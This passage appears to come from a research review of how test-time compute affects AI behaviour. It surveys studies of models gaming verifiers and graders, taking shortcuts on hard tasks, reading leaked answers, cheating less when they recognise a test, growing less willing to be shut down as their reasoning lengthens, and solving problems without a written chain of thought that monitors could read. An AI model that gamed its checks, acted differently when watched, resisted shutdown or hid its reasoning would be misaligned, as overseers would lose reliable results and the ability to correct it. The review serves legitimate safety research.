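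The large increase in cheating on coding tasks suggests that the models learned it in training, since all of them were trained on math and coding problems. But some of the original models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat, so part of the increase reflects greater ability. A reasoning model also usually writes much more before it answers than the original does, so most of these pairs differ in thinking time as well as training.

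The exception is a pair of OLMo models that both write out their reasoning. That pair had the smallest increase, 32%, perhaps because the earlier version had already learned from text written by two reasoning models. The later training also included a method other than reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

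Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner training experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. In each task, the model is given descriptions of some trains, told which ones go east, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the answer gives every listed train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing each train's direction without finding a rule. A stricter verifier renames the trains and checks the answer again, so a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works.

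Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model and changed only the verifier. A gap between the weak verifier's score and the stricter score appeared midway through training with the weak verifier and kept growing, but it stayed near zero in training with the stricter one. This shows that a model can learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes during training, and that fixing this particular mistake removes the exploit.

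### Learning to look for what the grader wants

Training can also teach a model the more flexible habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. A grader is any automated process that scores a model's output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls this habit reward-seeking. It is hard to see in ordinary tests, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

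The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

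They tested two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Both came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the study combines results, it measures such gaps in log odds, as Jenner and colleagues did for Leela's moves, because percentages already near 0 or 100 can't move much. On this scale, the gap in the promise test is 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

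In a simpler version of the method, the documents described only one party's preference. Models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. Putting two parties in direct conflict solved this. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favored party in three test models, which the researchers had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

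They also tested harmless choices in programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the o3 checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, developers and a fictional European law. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate test of the open model gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to exploit its tests shifted 86 percentage points toward the grader's preferences, while the original shifted 33.

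These results isolate the effect of training stage fairly well, but they can't show what more thinking would do at either stage. They also complicate the distinction between habit and discovery, because a reward-seeking model has learned its aim in training but can use its chain of thought to find new ways to score well with a grader it has never encountered. Such a model resembles the actor in Alex Turner's thought experiment, whose only aim is a high rating. The late checkpoint wasn't a pure example, since its behavior still varied with the task, and the released o3 had further training.

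### The same model with more time

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models, each at low and high effort, which holds each model's training fixed. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The OpenAI models and Gemini 3 Pro used their built-in low and high settings.

All six models exploited scoring errors more often at high reasoning effort. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, the chance of all six rates rising would be 1 in 64. The effect was small, though, and strongest in OpenAI's models. The error bars overlapped for three of the six models.

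The average also combines opposite effects. For every model, more effort reduced gaming in at least one environment. In the sales environment, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they thought longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. Both Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with reasoning switched off. These results are consistent with a little reflection correcting a habit of gaming, and longer reflection then leading models to harder-to-find exploits in some environments.

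Helff and colleagues found a much stronger effect in their train puzzles. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The same weak check was available at every setting, so the extra shortcuts depended on effort. Models without this kind of reinforcement learning produced none, including one that reasons before it answers. This training may therefore make a model willing to cheat, with longer thinking then giving it more opportunity to do so.

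These experiments come closest to isolating the effect of thinking time, but developers may have trained a model to work differently at each effort setting, not just to reason for longer. The train puzzles are also only one kind of task, with one loophole.

The chain of thought isn't enough to tell which cause is at work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with tools and opportunities to skip or interfere with checks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. A model may write a rationale for an exploit it would have attempted out of habit, or it may reason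 about an exploit in its activations without writing that reasoning down.

### Harder tasks bring more shortcuts

A model on a hard task has more reason to look for a shortcut, because honest work is less likely to succeed. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, using text games that came with a small set of files. They planted loopholes in the files so that a program could detect with certainty whether a model had used one.

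Researchers made three puzzles harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. Five models played each version ten times. For most models and games, cheating increased steadily with difficulty. The models' training stayed the same, but the researchers did not control how long the models thought. Harder puzzles may have led them to think longer, so longer thinking may or may not explain why they cheated more.

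Roth and colleagues also let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to find the hidden solution file, and after using it once they almost always used it again. If a model had a 5% chance of finding the file in each game, it would have about a 40% chance of finding it within ten. A model given more time in an environment can therefore find an exploit that a short test would miss, and it can form a habit of using that exploit within a single session, without further training.

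In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in science and math problems. They counted solutions in which a model guessed, tried out numbers or checked a remembered answer instead of doing the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Their share rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

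In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This small explicit search with an exact check found the right primes, but the model got credit on the benchmark for number theory it hadn't done. The three sets of problems differ in more than difficulty, and the automatic judge missed many of the shortcuts that human experts found, so the figures are rough and probably too low.

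Both studies tested instructions not to take shortcuts. In the text games, the instructions reduced cheating but did not end it. In one set of hard math problems, the strongest instruction lowered the share of correct answers from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. The models declined to answer 27.3% of the problems, up from none. Giving models an acceptable way to stop when they can't solve a problem honestly may therefore matter as much as forbidding the exploit.

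### A wrong goal or a muddle

Longer reasoning can also lead to mistakes that gain the model nothing. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant probabilities or code to the question. The answer was always two. In the version with probabilities, models were almost always right with little or no reasoning, but Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 85% to 90% as it reasoned longer, because it tried to use the irrelevant numbers.

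The researchers varied reasoning length either by giving models different reasoning budgets or by letting a model answer each question five times and ranking the answers by length. The budgets are better evidence about the effect of thinking time. When a model sets the length itself, an answer may be long because the reasoning has already gone wrong.

The two methods sometimes give different results. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was about 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest, but it did not drop this way with larger budgets. On logic puzzles, several models did better with larger budgets, while most did worse on the answers they had made longer themselves. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was mostly stable in the probability version and rose with larger budgets in the code version.

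On a safety questionnaire, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. Most other models showed no such change. Gema and colleagues treat this as a change in what the model expresses, which may not match what it would do.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being inconsistent. They ran a model many times on the same task and split its average error into two parts:

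$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across runs, and variance is the part that changes. Their measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 14, its squared error is 16 and its incoherence is zero. If it outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its average squared error is also 16, but its incoherence is 100%.

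Across the tasks and frontier models tested, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The increase was largest when a model happened to reason longer than usual on a question. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, so the main trend doesn't show that extra time causes the incoherence.

This is some evidence against the fear that long reasoning turns a model into a steady pursuer of a wrong goal. But the measure can make deliberate cheating look incoherent. Suppose a model cheats in a fraction *p* of its runs, and each cheat counts as an error of one. Its squared bias is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence is

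$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2+p(1-p)}=1-p$$

A model that cheats in one run out of ten scores 90% for incoherence, even if it plans every cheat carefully. Both accounts can therefore be true of the same model, and a low cheating rate doesn't show that the cheating is accidental.

### The low rates of late 2026

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than the earlier results might suggest. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up shared storage and deleted a file that another team was still using.

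The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
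| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rate is an average over scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, but not the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that more capable models exploit scoring errors more. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of exploitation, even though it is one of the most capable public models and presumably good at finding loopholes. Developers can apparently make a model much less likely to use the exploits it finds. However, the results don't isolate the effect of thinking time, because the models also differ in training and ability.

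A capable model may also cheat less because the test is easy for it. Roth and colleagues saw more cheating as tasks got harder, and a fixed set of tasks gets easier as models improve. A low cheating rate on today's scenarios therefore doesn't rule out a higher rate on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

Models may also behave well because they recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated at an average rate of about 10% on tasks with planted shortcuts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the model with the next-lowest rate. On one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, and the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

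The added line may have worked both by revealing a test and by making clear that the shortcut was unwelcome. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative and withdrew an earlier title that called the model paranoid. Some of the cheating was also easy to miss. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct verdicts for false alarms. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in the test for a public programming task.

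The same question applies to Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, a related model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers with access to the model's internal activity judged that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The post points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it made the results look better or worse.

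Apollo Research asks whether the fall in visible misbehavior means that models are becoming aligned or only better at doing what they think their grader rewards. A reward-seeking model would stop cheating wherever it expected a grader to punish cheating, so the low rates on the tracker fit both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers would need to run an experiment like the one on the o3 checkpoints, changing what a low-cheating model believes its grader rewards and checking whether it still behaves well. Running that experiment at several effort settings would also show whether longer thinking strengthens or weakens the model's restraint.

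## Whether more test-time compute is making frontier AI more search-driven

Developers can spend more test-time compute on a task by letting a model think longer, running many copies separately, having several copies work as a team, or putting a model inside a search program. Not all of these make a system more search-driven, because explicit search needs a score that selects among alternatives, and some extra computation only adds steps.

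### Steps and selection

| Extra computation | Adds steps to an attempt? | What selects among alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Longer chain of thought | Yes | The model's own judgment, if it compares attempts at all |
| More loops through the same layers | Yes | Nothing outside the network |
| More independent samples | No | A verifier, a reward model or a vote |
| A team of agents | Yes | The agents themselves, when they copy a result that looks better |
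| An outer search program | Yes | A score that the program applies repeatedly |

Giving an agent more steps can help much less than selecting the best of several attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on tasks where a program scores every attempt. In a machine learning task with a maximum score of 100, an agent running the open model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. For the cost of one twelve-hour agent, a user could run two six-hour agents and keep the better result. If scores are normally distributed with the spread the researchers measured, this would raise the six-hour average by about 6.7 points, compared with 0.7 from running one agent for twelve hours.

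In general, the expected best of *n* samples is

$$\mu+\sigma m_n$$

Here *μ* is the average score of one sample, *σ* is the spread, and *mₙ* is again the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Extra steps can raise *μ*, while selection adds *σmₙ*.

Teams of ten agents that shared notes averaged 79.0 on the same task, with a spread of 8.5. Single agents averaged about 52, with a spread of 11.8. For a budget of 100 agents, the formula predicts 92 for the best of ten teams and 82 for the best of 100 separate agents. The measured advantage was 17%, slightly more than predicted. One team of 100 produces only one result, so there is nothing to select from. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran such a team, ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher.

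In practice, steps and selection overlap. These agents could call the scoring program while they worked, so even one long session included some selection by score.

### Gains beyond the training range

A reasoning model might benefit from extra thought only up to the lengths it practiced in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls gains that continue past that point "compute extrapolation". Tillman defines a compute threshold *N* so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than *N* each, which keeps a few unusually long tasks from distorting the measure. A method shows compute extrapolation if spending more than *N* on a task still improves the result.

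Two numbers describe how well this works. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The slope *p* compares the gains beyond *N* with those that the earlier curve would predict:

$$\text{score}(C)=f(N)+p\,\big[f(C)-f(N)\big]$$

*C* is the compute spent on a task, and *f* is a curve fitted to the results below *N*. Suppose a model scores 50 at *N*, and every tenfold increase in compute up to *N* added 10 points. The curve then predicts a score of 70 at 100*N*. If the model actually scores 64 there, *p* is 0.7. If it never does better with more compute, its ceiling is 100.

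Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had little of this ability, and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't know how much compute developers spent on each training task.

Compute extrapolation, where a model makes good use of more compute than it had in training, would be some evidence of search, because a procedure that proposes, checks and tries again can keep going on problems longer than any in training. But a procedure that doesn't search can extrapolate too. A child who has learned to add three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones by taking more steps, without comparing alternatives.

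A single score per model is incomplete if scores keep rising with compute. The AI researcher Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, that such scores obscure trends in both capability and safety. He proposes that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute. He also wants developers' preparedness frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic heavy use. *metrics of model ability* (2026) adds the qualification that a score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes if performance levels off at a fairly low budget.

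In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for AISI. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average gain on four of the benchmarks from raising the token budget above the usual maximum.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
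|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. AISI concludes that fixed-budget tests can systematically understate what models can do.

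Part of the gain came from selecting among answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the share of solved questions by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points without it. The 9.3-point gain still depended on an answer key, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. A user without the key might not know which answer to keep.

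### Teams that build on each other's results

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 play ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that come without instructions. The agents shared a log of findings. The researchers prompted them to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and to keep one meaningful variation of their own. This works much like the evolutionary search in AlphaEvolve, except that the agents themselves decide what to copy.

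A team of three completed 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate agents, and it took 13 separate agents to match the team. A team of five completed 8.0%, which took 33 separate agents to match. Matching the teams therefore took about four to seven times as many agents working separately, and 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens.

The advantage came from four of the 25 games. On one of them, none of 64 single agents succeeded, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. With fewer than about 400,000 output tokens per agent, separate agents did better because coordination adds overhead. Teams of two did no better than two separate agents on TerminalBench, where the feedback may not reliably show which partial solution is better. This supports the view that teams help most when agents can use a score to decide what to copy.

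Such a search can put pressure on the score it optimizes. In another task, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognizes handwritten digits, which had to reach 99.4% accuracy on a hidden test. They got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best-known human solution. The agents never saw the test images, but they received feedback on their submissions. On a test the size of the standard set, 10,000 images, a program that is right about 99.3% of the time on new digits would still pass about one time in eight. A search through many small programs will therefore tend to include some that passed by luck.

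### Higher effort doesn't keep every success

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the effort setting of GPT-5.6-sol was raised from "high" to "xhigh" on 89 terminal tasks, the model solved five new ones but failed eight that it had solved before. A search with a perfect memory and an exact checker would not lose solutions when given more compute, so the extra thought in this test did not work like such a search.

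But they ran each task only once per setting. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 26 borderline tasks at both settings. At the higher setting, it would on average gain 6.5 tasks and lose 6.5 without any change in its ability. In a separate check with four runs per task, the reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that more thought makes particular problems harder, but they do show that a model can fail at the higher setting on tasks it solved at the lower one.

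An outer program can come closer to that guarantee. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort setting and raised it only after an answer failed a correctness check. This did at least as well as always using the highest setting for every model and benchmark, and it was cheaper for most of the proprietary models. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

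Higher effort also changed what the model did. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a project's history could contain the actual fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh". When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The extra computation had led to more searching, but much of it was for an existing answer. Performance can therefore rise with compute partly because the model finds leaked answers.

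### What larger bills mean

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, writes that many people misread the well-known charts of reasoning models' scores against test-time compute. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. If every 10 points take ten times the compute, going from 50 to 80 takes a thousand times as much. Best-of-*n* sampling can require even larger increases. With normally distributed scores, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises *mₙ*, the expected best score in standard deviations above the mean, only from 2.51 to 3.85.

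Higher spending on inference doesn't necessarily mean that a system searches harder, either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of higher spending. Models now take on tasks that would take a person longer, and they may also spend more relative to what a person would cost. Suppose an AI spends $10 on a job that would cost $100 if a person did it, and its successor spends $1,000 on a job that would cost $10,000. Spending has grown a hundredfold but is still a tenth of the human cost. Only a rise in that fraction would suggest that developers are using more compute per unit of work to get tasks done.

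### A trade between training and use

Developers can often reach the same score by training a model more or by letting it think longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes how OpenAI showed both options when it announced o1, with one chart of math scores against training compute and another against compute per problem.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). The paper's example for GPQA, a science benchmark, implies a smaller factor of about 14 (1.16 orders of magnitude). In that example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations that used 111,300.

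A worked example shows when the trade is worthwhile. If a model has *N* parameters, trains on *D* tokens, and writes *t* tokens for each of *Q* questions, its total compute is roughly

$$6ND+2NtQ$$

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same standard approximations for the compute needed to train a model and to produce a token. Suppose both models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, an older rule of thumb.

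| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Parameters | 289 billion | 91 billion |
| Tokens per question | 111,300 | 1.6 million |
| Compute per question | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |

The smaller model writes 14 times as many tokens per question but uses only 4.5 times as much compute, because each token takes fewer operations. Training it takes 9 × 10²⁴ fewer operations, but each question takes 2.3 × 10¹⁷ more, so the two models use the same total compute at about 40 million questions. The smaller model would therefore save compute for a laboratory that wants answers to a thousand research problems, but a company that expects billions of questions would do better to train the larger one.

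Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period, so a small model may never reach the score, however many tokens it uses. How much extra tokens help a small model relative to a larger one also depends on the benchmark. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger of two open OpenAI models gained 5.15 times as much per extra token as the smaller one, while on another benchmark the smaller model gained more.

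How developers expect a model to be used can also change how they should train it. Roberts and colleagues fixed the compute available at test time and asked what size of model would use it best. The compute needed for one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model can produce 70 samples from a one-billion-parameter model. They found that developers who plan to sample repeatedly should train much smaller models on far more data than the rule of thumb suggests. Their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and they counted a problem as solved if any sample was right, which assumes there is a way to recognize the right one.

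### How search becomes policy

Developers can also train a model on the results of a search, as AlphaZero's developers did with its tree search. Suppose the smaller model in the example works through a million practice questions at full length. A checker picks out the correct solutions, the developer trains the model on them, and the model then needs only a tenth as many tokens per question. The practice takes 2.9 × 10²³ operations and each later question saves 2.6 × 10¹⁷, so the savings match the compute used for practice after about 1.1 million questions. Training on the solutions adds comparatively little compute if they are short.

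This gives developers a strong reason to turn search into a learned policy when future questions resemble past ones. Doing so helps much less with a one-off problem, such as an open conjecture, because few similar questions would benefit from the training. Heavy search should therefore last longest on problems that are new, valuable and easy to check.

R1-Zero's training already did a small version of this with 16 answers per question. Public data don't show whether, or how far, companies repeat the cycle with much larger searches. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of AI ability falls by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes practice solutions cheaper to produce. Cheaper hardware and smaller models also contribute to that fall.

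An outer search also adds less when the policy is better. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol had high average scores and varied little between runs, so extra runs helped it less than they helped teams of the weaker Qwen model. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on ARC-AGI-3, where Sonnet 4.6 needed a team to make much progress.

### Solving problems without writing the steps

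Newer models also work out more before they write anything down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, including the need to reason in text. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

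*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a wider set of tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Astra's horizon without a chain of thought was probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra scored too close to the maximum for a precise estimate. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

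OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the ability to reason without a chain of thought partly to ordinary pretraining. Jeffrey Wang's team found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at this, and that some changes in architecture help too. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of eight, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with perplexity.

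This could be amortization. A student may need 40 minutes because they have to try several methods, while a network trained on many similar problems may pick the right one immediately. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly played strongly without any search. The link with perplexity fits this explanation, since pretraining rewards a model for getting more right in each forward pass.

Astra's results on serial tasks are harder to explain by recognition alone. In a chained lookup, for example, a model might read a shuffled list of invented employees and their managers, then name the person three levels above one of them. It has to find the second manager before it can look up the third, and memory of other lists doesn't help. Astra did much better than earlier models on these tasks, which suggests it carries out more steps in its activations.

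Astra may have a design that makes this easier. draganover cites a news report that it is a looped transformer, like Huginn. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI denies that Astra's thinking has moved into a hidden layer, and says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often but that this wasn't intentional. Every language model does some computation before each token, and the denial leaves open how much Astra does.

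A model can take more hidden steps without searching. A chained lookup, for example, follows one path and compares no alternatives. To demonstrate search, an experiment would have to find rival candidates inside the network, like the competing routes in the Sokoban network, and show that changing their relative strength changes the answer. Task scores can't show this. On present evidence, amortization together with longer sequences of internal steps is the simpler explanation, though a looped network could learn to do more than that.

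### Observations that would distinguish the two futures

Researchers could look for the following signs as new models appear:

| What to measure | If AI becomes more search-driven | If AI becomes more amortized |
|---|---|---|
| Performance against compute on the same tasks | New models keep improving at budgets where old ones levelled off | New models match the old ones' best scores with little compute |
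| Spending as a share of what a person would cost | Rises for tasks of the same kind | Stays level or falls |
| The gap between one attempt and the best of many | Stays large on hard tasks | Shrinks as single attempts improve |
| Results without feedback from a scorer | Fall sharply | Change little |
| Activity inside models that don't write their reasoning | Rival answers compete, and editing them changes the outcome | One answer develops without rivals |

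In measurements of performance against compute, Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models score higher at the same number of tokens, as we would expect from amortization. They can also usually use more tokens before their scores peak, as we would expect from a shift toward search. The gain per extra token has shown no consistent trend. So a model can need less search for familiar work but still use more on problems that earlier models couldn't solve at any budget.

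The curves would be more useful for safety if evaluators plotted both the score that guides the system and an independent check of what people wanted. Gao and colleagues did this with their proxy and gold reward models. If the two scores separate as the compute budget grows, the system is using the extra computation to find errors in the guiding score, whether through longer thought, more samples or larger teams.
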